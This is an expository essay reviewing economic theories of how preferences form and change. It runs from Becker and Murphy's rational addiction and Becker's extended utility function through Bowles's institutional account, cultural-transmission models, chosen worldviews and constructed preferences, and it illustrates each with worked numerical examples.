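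The theory does reproduce some familiar patterns of addiction. Suppose a smoker has built up a stock S of past smoking, half of which fades each period, and she smokes 0.8 × S − 6 cigarettes a day. At a stock of 20 she smokes 10, which exactly replaces what fades. At 22 she smokes 11.6 while only 11 fades, so the habit grows. At 18 she smokes 8.4 while 9 fades, so the habit shrinks until she quits. The steady level of 10 is therefore unstable, and few people will stay near it. Becker and Murphy think this is why so many people smoke either a lot or not at all.

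A temporary shock can push someone over such a threshold. Becker and Murphy mention soldiers who became addicted under the stress of Vietnam. Most of those veterans gave up drugs after coming home, but many didn't, and some turned to alcohol instead. In the example, a bad year that lifted a man's stock from 18 to 22 would leave him with a growing habit after the stress had passed. The theory also implies that a person who quits a very strong addiction will do it abruptly, since each cigarette makes the next harder to refuse.

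Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, reviewed biomedical research on opiates and found support for the assumption that past use raises present use, but also for the importance of cues and self-control, which are harder to reconcile with a consistent plan. Even if past use does raise present use, it could do so by changing either a taste or a shadow price.

Fixing tastes also does not settle what a drug policy will do, since two models that both fix them lead to nearly opposite conclusions about heroin. In the 1977 model, taxing a harmful drug or jailing dealers mainly takes money from addicts without reducing their use much. Becker and Murphy conclude that, given enough time, people usually respond more to the price of addictive goods than to the price of other things, and that severe punishments would greatly reduce heroin use in the long run. Taking more heroin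 lowers a hidden stock in the earlier model and raises it in the later one.

Becker and Murphy cited the response to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health as evidence that smokers look ahead. By one estimate, the new information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34% eleven years later. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, though the worst harm to them was decades away. This is strong evidence that smokers don't ignore the future completely, but it doesn't show that they weigh it correctly.

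Expected prices offer a sharper test. Suppose a government announces in January that a large cigarette tax will start in July. A smoker who looks ahead should cut down at once, because smoking in spring will strengthen a habit that will soon cost more, while one who ignores the future will carry on until July. Researchers have to measure smoking rather than sales, since people may stock up before the tax starts. Some studies of addictive drugs have found the drop in current use that the theory predicts. Results for habits in general are more mixed. Jacobs reports that Pashardes found forward-looking behaviour in British consumption data, while Muellbauer found signs of myopia in American data.

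Even a clear success would not settle whether smokers behave like Becker and Murphy's addict, because a smoker who looks ahead but lacks self-control might also cut down in January. She might also pay to have fewer options, for example by handing a friend £500 to keep if she smokes again. Becker and Murphy's addict has no reason to do this, because she always follows her own best plan. Becker and Murphy say that more than language separates them from theorists who describe an addict as two personalities fighting for control. They are right about this, because the two accounts lead to different predictions about what people will do.

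Critics have also objected that the theory portrays addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because a divorce or the loss of a job has made them miserable, and that they would be more miserable without the drug. Jacobs cites Becker's later reply that a person may reasonably gamble on not getting hooked and lose. Both replies allow for unhappy addicts, but they are less convincing about addicts who say they want to stop and can't. Becker and Murphy compare these addicts to single people who say they want to marry, and take them to mean that they would stop if they found a way to make the benefits of stopping exceed the costs.

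But some smokers seem to mean that they wish they didn't want to smoke. Emmett's *De gustibus est disputandum* (2006) replies to Stigler and Becker in the voice of Frank Knight, who died five years before their paper came out. The title drops the "non" from theirs, making tastes a proper subject for dispute. The imaginary Knight is rude about the philosophy behind the paper and has little to say about its results. The real Knight did argue in the 1920s that people chiefly want better wants, not just satisfaction of the ones they have. In the household model, Nadia can ask whether learning to enjoy music is a good investment given her tastes, but not whether she should have those tastes. Stigler and Becker could fairly reply that they were trying to predict behaviour, not tell anyone how to live, but people who ask themselves Knight's question sometimes behave differently afterwards.

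### Becker's extended utility function

According to Dabbs, Becker came to find the 1977 approach unsatisfactory because tastes were too important to ignore. In his Nobel lecture, Becker (1992) said that to understand discrimination, economists had to widen preferences to include prejudice and hatred of particular groups. If some employers hate a minority and others don't, the obvious description is that their tastes differ.

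In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) put experience and society into the utility function itself. In simplified form, the extended function is

U(goods, P, S).

P is personal capital, which includes past consumption and other experiences that affect a person's utility now or later. S is social capital, the influence of family, friends and others around her. She can build P through her own choices, as Nadia did with music, but she has much less control over S. Both stocks wear away unless renewed. Altman (2018), in *Extending the theoretical lenses of behavioral economics*, quotes Becker as calling the two kinds of capital "constraints that operate through preferences".

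Everyone has the same extended function, but two people with different P and S will rank the same goods differently. In everyday language, the adults of the fish-eating village and the mutton-eating one have different tastes. In Becker's terms, they differ in personal capital but share a function under which, roughly, people like what they ate as children. The claim that tastes are universal has become a claim that experience affects everyone's tastes by the same rule.

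That claim is much easier to believe, and much less surprising. Bowles could accept most of it. If a market or a school changes P or S, it changes how people rank the things they can choose, which is what he means by an endogenous preference. Becker still assumes more foresight than many of his critics do, since his consumers consider how today's choices will affect their later capital. But he now agrees with them that experience changes people's ordinary likes and dislikes.

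Some recent critics are closer to Becker than they suggest. Grüne-Yanoff's *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes* reviews a 2023 book in which David Kreps urges other economists to model changes in motivation. Kreps complains that Becker relies too heavily on variables nobody can observe. Yet he praises economists who make a person's utility depend on which identity she has in mind, such as employee or parent, and he models this by making identity an input to the utility function. Grüne-Yanoff can't see how this differs in kind from what Becker did. An identity isn't much easier to observe than a stock of social capital, so Kreps's complaint applies to his own model too.

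## The case that institutions and experience form preferences

By 1996 Becker agreed that experience changes what people like, but other economists had been saying so for about a century. Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people learn what counts as a decent life by copying those ranked just above them. He thought this shaped even their sense of beauty. A hand-made silver spoon works no better than a machine-made one, but people find it lovelier, and Veblen suspected that much of what they enjoyed was really its cost. His argument is close to Stigler and Becker's account of fashion, in which people always want distinction and only the means of getting it change.

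Gintis (1972), in *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development*, made a claim that is harder to fit into their theory. He argued that people's welfare depends on what they are as well as on what they have, and that economic institutions affect both. Bowles (2023), in *Herbert Gintis and the societal origins of preferences*, a memoir of his half-century of work with Gintis, explains how Gintis thought institutions affect what people are. Parents, teachers and advertisers deliberately try to change what other people want, but Gintis thought that people's daily activities had a larger and less visible effect. Someone who can't afford concerts or recordings, for example, won't develop a taste for classical music.

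Stigler and Becker would say that this person never built up any music capital, which is nearly the same claim. The disagreement over work is larger. Someone who spends years in a job that never lets her decide anything may become less able to make decisions and less interested in making them. An economist who counted only her wages and boredom would miss these changes, which are most of the job's effect on her.

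Gintis also found, in a 1971 paper, that schooling raises earnings mostly for reasons other than higher cognitive skill. Bowles had seen something similar in Nigeria, where managers paid men with four years of primary school much more than unschooled men to unload trucks. The two came to think that schools raise pay partly by changing pupils' preferences, for instance by making them more patient or more willing to take orders. But Gintis admitted that social scientists couldn't yet know how much different institutions change people. Becker later called Gintis's work pioneering but thought ideology had marred it.

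### Hobbes's mushrooms

Bowles returned to the argument in 1998 with evidence from psychology, anthropology and experimental economics. He began with Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to imagine men who spring out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. A government could restrain such people and a market could serve them, but neither could have shaped their wants, which they had from the start.

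Bowles thinks this fiction made economic theory much simpler but left out something important. He cites the political theorist Michael Taylor's suggestion that living under a central authority may itself produce the opportunism that Hobbes wanted the state to curb. If Taylor is right, someone who concluded from people's behavior under a state that they need one would be mistaking an effect of the state for a reason to have it.

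Adam Smith, Edmund Burke, Karl Marx and Friedrich Hayek all believed that markets shape character, though they disagreed about whether the effect was good. Bowles complains that writers on this theme rarely explained how it happens, and instead just observed that certain kinds of economy went with certain kinds of people.

He also argues that economists have their own reason to study how preferences form, because workers' preferences affect wages and output, which economists have always tried to explain. A shopper who buys a pineapple doesn't need to know the seller's character, because she can see what she is getting. But an employer can't write a contract that specifies how hard someone will work, so the output he gets for a given wage depends partly on the worker's attitude to work. Because the job may last for years, the employer also has time to change that attitude.

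### A test for an acquired preference

Suppose a firm starts paying its sales staff by commission, and they stop helping one another. They may like helping as much as before, but it now costs them money. Under Bowles's criterion, a preference must also explain behaviour outside the institution that produced it. If the staff move to a firm that pays a flat salary and still don't help anyone, the commission seems to have changed more than their incentives. But it may have changed their beliefs rather than their preferences, since they could have learned that colleagues don't return favours and carried that belief to the new firm.

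Bowles thinks people pick up most preferences much as they pick up an accent, without choosing to. Mere exposure to something can make them like it. They also apply habits that work in one part of life to other parts, and they adjust their values to fit what they find themselves doing. The psychologist Leon Festinger expected a factory worker who became a foreman to take on foremen's opinions quite quickly, because his old opinions would clash with giving orders.

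In an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, less than four hours of working on assigned tasks changed people's attitudes to apparently unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society. This suggests that what people learn from a task can affect their attitudes well beyond it, though an experiment this short can't show that the effect lasts.

### Five ways institutions might change preferences

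Bowles lists five ways institutions shape preferences: they frame choices, affect people's motives, favour certain norms, set the tasks people do, and influence how one generation teaches the next.

People behave differently when the same choice is framed as a market transaction. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had one person propose how to divide $10 with another. In one version, the second person could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In another, the second person had to accept it. Some proposers got their role by chance and were told they were dividing a sum of money. Others earned the role by doing well in a quiz and were told they were making an exchange. Proposers in the market-like setting offered significantly less in both versions.

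Bowles thinks that a market setting brings out selfish behaviour that people were already capable of, rather than making them selfish. A choice made in a market might later become a habit outside it, but he knew of no evidence that this happens. Framing counts as a change of preference only on his broad definition, and it had not yet met his own test of persistence.

Economists call the effect on motives crowding out, meaning that a reward or a fine weakens a moral or intrinsic motive. Psychologists explain it by people's desire to feel competent and in charge of what they do. Someone who gives blood without pay can think of it as her own generous decision, which is harder once she is paid. In a field experiment with 1,261 prospective donors in Kansas City and Denver, offering money made people who had often given blood substantially less likely to give. Bowles does not treat this as a case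 against markets, since close supervision and imposed deadlines seem to weaken motivation in a similar way, and the wide choice that markets offer might even strengthen it.

The argument about norms concerns what Bowles calls "nice traits", such as a habit of cooperating, which benefit whoever deals with the person who has them. Suppose a cooperator always spends £1 to give her partner £5. If everyone meets partners at random, cooperators and non-cooperators are equally likely to receive help, so cooperators end up £1 poorer on average. But suppose people tend to meet their own kind, as they might in a village where like-minded families live close together. If δ measures this tendency, with 0 for random meetings and 1 for complete separation, and p is the share of cooperators in the population, then

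chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator = δ + (1 − δ) × p

chance that a non-cooperator meets a cooperator = (1 − δ) × p.

The difference is δ, so cooperating pays when δ × £5 is more than £1, that is, when δ is above 0.2. If people copy those who do well, cooperation will spread in the village and die out in a large anonymous market. Markets also make it harder to punish cheats or build a good reputation, because buyers and sellers come and go.

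Bowles compares two markets in Thailand. Wholesale buyers of rice can easily check its quality, and they deal with sellers impersonally. Nobody can judge the quality of raw rubber at the point of sale, so traders rely on personal relationships and trust. This fits the theory that institutions shape preferences, but a selfish trader would also deal honestly if cheating would lose him future business. To show that the rubber market changes preferences, a researcher would need to find that its traders are more honest even when nobody could catch them. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) tested the effects of markets more directly in an experiment and found that anonymity and market competition both made people less socially minded. Traits such as trust aren't always good for everyone else, since firms that fix prices do better if they trust each other.

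Studies of the tasks people do at work provide some of Bowles's best evidence. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found that men in the United States, Japan and Poland who used their own judgement at work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in their children. Kohn's team found some evidence that independent people choose independent jobs, but their longitudinal data also pointed to a robust effect of jobs on personality. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. These results meet the part of Bowles's criterion that requires effects to carry over to other situations. But the workers were still in the jobs that had changed them, so the results can't show whether the effect would outlast the job.

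An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer comes closer to showing this. Groups of five people chose how much money to contribute to a common pool. Each person did best by contributing nothing under the ordinary rules, but some groups started under modified rules, in which a random assignment of payoffs made it best to contribute as much as possible. After eight rounds, all the groups played seven more under the ordinary rules. Among groups that had been allowed to talk, those that had started under the modified rules contributed significantly less in these later rounds than the others, and their members said they had thought less about fairness.

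Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that rules that make good behaviour profitable give people no practice in behaving well for its own sake. Everyone faced the same rules at the end, so different incentives can't explain the result, but different beliefs about other people might. People who had spent eight rounds persuading each other to contribute against their own interest had more reason to trust their group.

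Through the last channel, cultural transmission, an economy affects who brings up children and what they teach. In closed farming communities, children learned mainly from family and neighbours. Bowles, following the philosopher Ernest Gellner, thinks specialists now teach children in schools because modern economies need people who can communicate precisely with strangers. If schools prepare children for work, teachers should reward the same traits that employers do. Richard Edwards found that supervisors rated workers highly if their peers called them dependable, punctual and tactful, and poorly if their peers called them creative or independent. Peter Meyer found that the same traits predicted high-school grades, even among pupils with similar test scores.

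In his memoir of Gintis, Bowles describes this match as a stunning confirmation of their theory. He was more cautious in 1998, when he said that the match wasn't a satisfactory basis for generalising and that nobody knew whether schools produce the traits they reward. His caution seems right, because a teacher may give good marks to punctual children without making any child more punctual.

### How parents can keep two tastes alive

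Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, formalized the idea of cultural transmission. In their model, each family has one parent and one child, and each parent has one of two traits, such as thrift or a love of spending. A share q of parents are thrifty. Thrifty parents pass on their trait directly with probability da, and spendthrift parents with probability db. A child who doesn't take after the parent copies a randomly chosen adult, who is thrifty with probability q.

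Thrift loses a child when a thrifty parent fails to pass it on and the child then copies a spendthrift. The share of all families in which this happens is q × (1 − da) × (1 − q). It gains a child when a spendthrift parent fails and the child copies a thrifty adult, which happens in a share (1 − q) × (1 − db) × q. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives

change in q = q(1 − q)(da − db).

If da and db were fixed, the trait with the higher number would eventually take over. Earlier models by biologists and anthropologists mostly worked like this, and they needed further assumptions to explain why societies remain diverse. Bisin and Verdier instead let parents choose how hard to try to pass on their own trait. They assume "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences. A thrifty mother thinks her son will be worse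 off if he spends everything, even if he will enjoy it. In a shorter paper on this assumption, Bisin and Verdier (2001) contrast it with the perfect empathy of models that follow Stigler and Becker.

Suppose having a thrifty child instead of a spendthrift one is worth 0.6 to a thrifty parent. Her effort makes no difference if the child would have become thrifty anyway by copying someone else, which has probability q. A little more effort is therefore worth 0.6 × (1 − q) to her. If the total cost of effort is half its square, a little more effort costs da, so she stops when

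da = 0.6(1 − q).

If spendthrift parents mind half as much about having a thrifty child, the same reasoning gives db = 0.3q.

| Thrifty share, q | Thrifty parents' effort, da | Spendthrift parents' effort, db | Change in q per generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.03 | +0.046 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.038 |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.27 | −0.019 |

Thrifty parents make less effort to pass on thrift when it is common, because their children can pick it up from neighbours. If q is the thrifty share of the population, their effort equals that of other parents when 0.6(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 2/3. Unless everyone starts with the same taste, the population moves towards this mixture, and neither taste disappears.

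Institutions can shape preferences by changing what parents worry about. Suppose the government introduces a generous state pension, and thrifty parents then worry only half as much about a spendthrift child. Their effort falls to 0.3(1 − q), and the thrifty share eventually settles at one half. An economist who took tastes as given might correctly predict how much less today's adults would save, but would miss the further fall in saving as thrift became rarer over the following generations.

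In the original example, the efforts of the two groups cancel out when q is 2/3. If both groups stopped trying, children would copy adults at random and the share would stay the same. But if only one group stopped, its share would shrink.

Bisin and Verdier also consider a version in which a parent's lesson takes hold only if an adult outside the family reinforces it. Parents in the majority then get more from their effort, and a society can lose its diversity. With the same values of 0.6 and 0.3, thrift takes over if more than a third of people start with it and dies out if fewer do.

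### Preferences and the Lucas critique

Attitudes to risk may depend on experience in a similar way. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, Palacios-Huerta and Santos (2004) model an economy in which people can't insure against every risk. In the model, people's exposure to risks from inside and outside the market shapes how much they dislike risk in general. The paper also presents evidence that people's aversion to risk responds to how markets are arranged.

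A farmer may avoid a profitable crop because it fails every few years. In a standard model, crop insurance makes her more willing to plant it because she has less to lose, while her attitude to risk stays the same. If exposure to risk forms that attitude, insurance may also change how she feels about the risks that remain. She might become bolder because she has had fewer losses, or more timid because she is no longer used to bad years. A forecast based on her old choices could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much she plants.

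The macroeconomist Robert Lucas pointed out a closely related problem in 1976. A policy based on a past pattern can fail because it changes the beliefs that the pattern depended on. For example, a government may notice that unemployment has usually been low when inflation was high. If it then raises inflation on purpose, workers will come to expect higher prices and ask for higher wages, and unemployment may not fall.

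Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, discusses how Bowles extends this critique to preferences in his later book *The Moral Economy*. Suppose 100 residents of a town volunteer to clear its footpaths, and the council has found that each £1 it takes off their bus fares brings in ten more. It forecasts that paying people £5 will raise the total to 150. But if the payment makes the work feel like a badly paid job, 60 of the original volunteers may stay at home, leaving only 90. The estimate that was accurate for bus fares would then be wrong for payments.

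Macroeconomists responded to Lucas by building models on tastes and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. If policy also changes tastes, that response is not enough, and they need to find out how tastes form. The Bisin and Verdier model does this for thrift. It assumes fixed rules for how thrift is passed on and lets the share of thrifty people change. But those rules could also change, for example if a government opened boarding schools.

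How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, notes that financial incentives sometimes work as planned, sometimes do nothing and sometimes backfire. If a payment leads two of a council's 100 volunteers to quit, the council can safely ignore the problem. Many economists who leave tastes out of their models still worry about them when discussing policy. Bowles quotes a 1995 magazine column in which Becker himself complained that the American welfare system "corrupts the values transmitted to children".

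### Can these models explain anything?

The old worry about ad hoc explanation applies to culture as much as to individual tastes. Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, observes that people often use social norms to explain differences between societies when differences in resources and technology don't seem to be enough. He adds that economists are often reluctant to include norms in their models. Their reluctance is understandable, because if norms can be used to explain whatever other factors don't, no evidence could count against the explanation.

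Models of cultural transmission can look just as flexible. One version of Bisin and Verdier's model produces lasting diversity and the other produces uniformity. Their survey *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (2023) describes a version by Wu and Zhang with three political ideologies, left, right and centre. If people at each extreme mind their children joining the opposite extreme at least twice as much as becoming moderates, the moderates eventually disappear. If they mind it less than twice as much, all three groups survive. A modeller who knew only which groups had survived could always choose assumptions that produced that outcome.

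But these models also predict how parents behave. In the version that preserves diversity, parents put less effort into passing on their own trait as it becomes more common. In the version that produces uniformity, their effort rises until half of people share the trait, then falls. A researcher could check whether parents in a religious minority become less likely to pay for religious schools as the minority grows. This is easier to observe than Becker's stocks of personal capital, and the results could count against either version.

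Researchers can also look for causes that people's existing preferences couldn't have produced. Robert Edgerton found that herding peoples value independence more than farming peoples do. Independent people might choose to become herders, so he also compared places by how well the land suited herding, which a taste for independence couldn't have caused. The correlation was only slightly weaker. The land might still affect values in some other way, perhaps because cattle are easy to steal and herders have to defend them.

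Edgerton also found that farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. Bowles takes this as a sign that people absorb the values of those around them as well as the values that suit their own work. His model of cultural evolution allows for this, because if people tend to copy whatever is common, a trait can survive even when those who have it do worse than those who don't. Since conformity could sustain almost any trait, evidence like Edgerton's is especially necessary to constrain this model.

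Bowles conceded in 1998 that few of his five effects had enough support to convince a confirmed sceptic, and that economists had produced many more theories of changing preferences than tests of them. The political scientist Robert Lane had suggested that buying and selling teach people that they can control their own lives, because they see others respond to their actions. Bowles found this plausible but knew of no evidence for or against it.

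Bowles also said that nobody knew how values learned in one setting spread to others, or how long they last after a person leaves that setting. This is a serious gap because he defines an acquired preference by its persistence. He still concluded that reason and evidence pointed strongly towards endogenous preferences, and by 2023 he thought that anyone who said so risked sounding banal. Kranton was also persuaded in 2017, but thought the mechanism by which incentives lead to worse social outcomes was still largely hidden.

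## Preferences as chosen or constructed

In Bowles's account, people seldom choose their preferences, but they sometimes try to change what they want. A lawyer may decide to care less about promotion, and a convert may try to enjoy prayer. Some economists have built models in which people choose their preferences in this way. Many psychologists make the more radical claim that people often have no ranking of the options until they have to choose.

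### Choosing a worldview

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model a person who adopts a worldview through which she judges her experiences. A worldview gives every action a score. She can hold a mixture of worldviews, which gives each action a weighted average of the scores from those worldviews. In each period, she chooses an action and the worldview she will hold in the next period. She can change her worldview without penalty, but she can't bind her later selves, who will act on whatever worldview they hold at the time.

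When she thinks about a future action, she considers both how she will rate it at the time and how she rates it now:

value = (1 − λ) × score under her future worldview + λ × score under her present one.

A person with a low λ has what Bernheim and his co-authors call high mindset flexibility, because she mostly defers to the person she will become.

Suppose Elena is an ambitious lawyer who could become a teacher, and could also adopt a worldview that prizes a simple life.

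| Worldview | Score for law | Score for teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambition | 8 | 2 |
| Simple life | 0 | 10 |

If she stays ambitious, she will stay in law, and each future year is worth 8 to her. If she adopts the simple-life worldview, she will teach, and each year is worth

(1 − λ) × 10 + λ × 2 = 10 − 8λ.

If λ is 0.1, this comes to 9.2, so she converts. If λ is 0.5, it comes to 6, so she remains a lawyer, even though she knows she would be more satisfied as a teacher who valued a simple life.

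Bernheim and colleagues prove that if a person is inflexible enough, a worldview will last when its top-scoring action scores higher under it than under any other worldview. Ambition meets this condition because law, its top-scoring action, scores 8 under ambition and 0 under the simple-life worldview.

But suppose law scored 9 under the simple-life worldview instead, because contented people enjoy most jobs. Elena would then like to be a contented lawyer. She can't simply convert, because a fully contented Elena would leave to teach, which her ambitious self rates at only 2. If she is fairly inflexible, she therefore adopts some contentment and stays in law. Her next self minds teaching less and moves a little further towards contentment. Elena eventually becomes a contented teacher, and her flexibility affects only how long this takes.

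Elena foresees all this, but Bernheim and his co-authors also consider naive people, who wrongly expect to keep each worldview they adopt. If every action they might choose has a worldview tailored to it, they too eventually stop switching. Each new worldview scores its favourite action higher than the previous worldview scored its own, so they can't return to an earlier one.

### When a compromise lasts

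Bernheim and his co-authors conjectured that people with low flexibility would end up with a single pure worldview. Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, proves that they may not. Liu gives an example with two worldviews and three actions, which could be places to live.

| Worldview | Suburb | City centre | Remote farm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 0 | 1 | −3 |
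| Country | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Omar holds the two worldviews in equal parts. He rates the city centre at (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −3) = −1, and the farm the same, so he lives in the suburb. If he adopted the city worldview and moved to the centre, each year there would be worth

(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ.

This is negative when λ is above one half. Omar then stays in the suburb permanently and never adopts a pure worldview, even though adopting one is free and he would keep either one if he had it.

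Compromise is easier to sustain when there are more worldviews. Suppose each worldview has its own favourite place, which every other worldview scores at −3, and all of them score the suburb at 0. For someone who starts with an equal mixture, the compromise lasts if λ is above one half with two worldviews, three eighths with three, and one third with four. With more worldviews, each has a smaller share in the mixture, so converting to any one of them looks worse.

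The result depends on the worldviews agreeing exactly about the suburb. Liu also proves that if each action a person might choose has just one worldview that scores it highest, any equilibrium path eventually leads to a pure worldview, however flexible the person is. But this can take a very long time. Suppose Omar's λ is 0.75, he gives each year 95% of the weight of the year before, and no score differs from those in the table by more than 0.0001. Under Liu's formula, the chance that he leaves the suburb within 20 years is then at most about 2%. An economist who watched him for those 20 years would probably conclude that his preferences were stable, even if his outlook had been shifting throughout.

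### What does the choosing?

Elena's conversion depends on the scores in her table, her flexibility, how much she discounts the future and the worldview she starts with, all of which the theory takes as given. The theory also requires the scores to mean more than they do in the standard model, where any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking of outcomes that are certain. Suppose the simple-life worldview gave 5 to law and 15 to teaching, instead of 0 and 10. Someone who held it would behave exactly as before, but an ambitious Elena with λ at 0.5 would now convert, because converting would be worth 8.5 to her and staying only 8. The theory therefore assumes a fixed scale for comparing satisfaction across worldviews, which looks much like a deeper preference.

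When λ is zero, the theory comes very close to Becker's extended utility function. Elena would adopt whichever worldview would leave her most satisfied, and that worldview would serve as personal capital. When λ is above zero, her present outlook also counts, so she can turn down a change that she knows would make her happier. Her selves at different dates may then disagree about how her life should go, whereas Becker's consumer follows one plan throughout. The theory keeps fixed inputs like Becker's but drops his single plan. This seems an improvement, since many parents would refuse a pill that made them happily indifferent to their children.

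*Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2022) presents a related theory in which the deeper preference is explicit. In its example, an employer ranks job candidates by education, experience and gender. She can change her preferences by making an attribute relevant or irrelevant, for example by deciding to ignore gender. She decides which attributes should count by consulting a "meta-preference", a ranking of the preferences she could have. Beneath these preferences she has a fixed ranking of candidates' attributes, which the paper describes as her fundamental preference.

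In the theory, a person changes her preferences more than once because she becomes aware of attributes at different times. If she could reconsider every attribute at once, she would go straight to the preferences she most wanted and never change again. The order in which she becomes aware of attributes can affect the preferences she ends up with. For example, two voters with the same initial preferences may learn a politician's party and his corruption in different orders. The one who learns the party first may come to support him and then treat the corruption as irrelevant, while the other ends up opposing him.

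This theory can be tested against people's choices. An employer who has really stopped caring about gender must be indifferent between any two candidates who differ only in gender. She also can't start caring about gender again unless she has since changed her mind about some other attribute, one she didn't change her mind about when she stopped caring about gender.

Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences second-order. A smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke has one, and *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests using such preferences as evidence of who people wish to be. But a second-order preference also has to come from somewhere, and explaining it with a third-order one raises the same question. Every model has to stop at some ranking and treat it as exogenous. Theories of chosen preferences can therefore explain why someone wants to teach, but they still have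 to take some way of judging wants as given.

### Preferences made on the spot

All these theories assume that a person can consult one or more rankings. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, doubt that somebody browsing a film-streaming service has a ranking of everything on it. If she settles on an order as she scrolls, she has acquired new preferences. Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while choosing.

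Some of the best-known evidence comes from preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in the early 1970s. Suppose Ruth can have either a 90% chance of £10 or a 10% chance of £90. She chooses the first bet, but when asked the lowest price at which she would sell each one, she says £8 for the first and £12 for the second. If her choice and her prices came from one transitive ranking, she would have to prefer £8 to £12. A common explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose between bets, and more on the size of the prize when they price them.

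Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tried to show that what people will pay for a bottle of wine can depend on an irrelevant number. Ariely recalls that the subjects were 55 students in a marketing research class. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number, which are effectively random. A student whose number ended in 23 first said whether she would pay $23 for a product, and then bid for it in an auction. According to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same team, the products were worth between $10 and $100 and included computer equipment, wine, chocolates and books.

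The fifth of the class with the highest last two Social Security digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Their relative bids were sensible, but the general level was arbitrary. Ariely and his co-authors concluded that a demand curve estimated from market data need not reveal what consumers truly prefer.

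The students' consistency suggests that they did have some preferences. They seem to have known that they would rather have the keyboard than the trackball, but not how much money either was worth to them. Their rankings of the goods may have existed before the experiment, and they may have made up only the dollar values during it. That would still be a problem for economists, who usually measure the strength of a preference by what people will pay.

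The size of the effect is also in doubt, and a random number may not usually triple what people will pay. Each fifth of the class had only 11 of the 55 students. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods. They found none for lotteries, although Chapman and Johnson had reported in 1999 that anchors taken from Social Security numbers changed people's valuations of lotteries.

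If people construct their preferences, an economist can't treat a ranking as an input to a choice, because the ranking doesn't exist until the choice is under way. The inputs would have to include the wording of the question and whatever else shapes the answer, such as the memories, social setting and sense of identity that *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses to explain preferences. A fixed ranking is still a good approximation when a person gives much the same answer however the question is asked.

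### Discovering what one likes

Many economists reply that unstable choices are a sign of inexperience. Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have stable tastes but have to discover them through practice. Some experiments fit this view. In the Allais paradox, people choose between lotteries in ways that violate the independence condition of expected utility theory. Van de Kuilen and Wakker found that people violated it less often with practice if they saw the results of their choices, but not if they didn't.

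In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) modelled how people learn their own tastes and found that this learning often stops early. Their consumer, Alice, has fixed tastes in fruit but doesn't know what they are until she has eaten at least a mouthful of each. She understands this, and sometimes tries a fruit just to find out whether she likes it, but doing so means giving up something she already knows she enjoys.

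Suppose someone can always have bread, which gives her 5 units of utility. She has never tried a kumquat, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it would give her 8 units and an 80% chance that it would give her 2. On average she expects 3.2 units from trying one, which is 1.8 less than she would get from bread. If she likes kumquats, she will gain 3 units each time she has the chance to eat one again, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units per later chance. Even if she values the future as much as the present, she should try one only if she expects more than three later chances to eat one.

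So Alice may never learn her taste for foods that are rare or expensive, and she learns less if she is poor or impatient. Her mistakes also become lopsided, because if she wrongly expects to like kumquats, she will probably try one and find out, but if she wrongly expects to hate them, she may avoid them all her life. Her choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what she would most enjoy. Delaney and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment and confirmed nearly every prediction they could check, although people made even more mistakes than the model implied.

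This weakens the economists' reply as well as supporting it. If practice always revealed people's true tastes, an economist could ignore beginners' mistakes and study experienced consumers. But in this model, a woman of 70 who has never bought a kumquat may be as wrong about her own tastes as she was at 20, so 50 years of stable choices don't show that she has found her true tastes.

Choices that become stable with repetition do not show that the person already had a taste to discover. Delaney and his co-authors assume that Alice's true tastes exist and never change. Other experimenters have found that people's choices can converge on an item's true value with repetition, but they had set that value themselves. Their results show that people can learn what something is worth when there is a fact to learn, which is consistent with the view that preferences are constructed.

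A better test would give people different starting points and then plenty of the same experience. If they have similar tastes to discover, the groups should converge. Ariely and his co-authors did something like this with an unpleasant noise. They asked some people whether they would listen to it for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents, then asked everyone to name a price. The 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40, and hearing the noise repeatedly did not close the gap. This favours construction, at least for the price of something people rarely buy. Discovery may better describe preferences among foods people eat every week, since people have had many chances to compare them.

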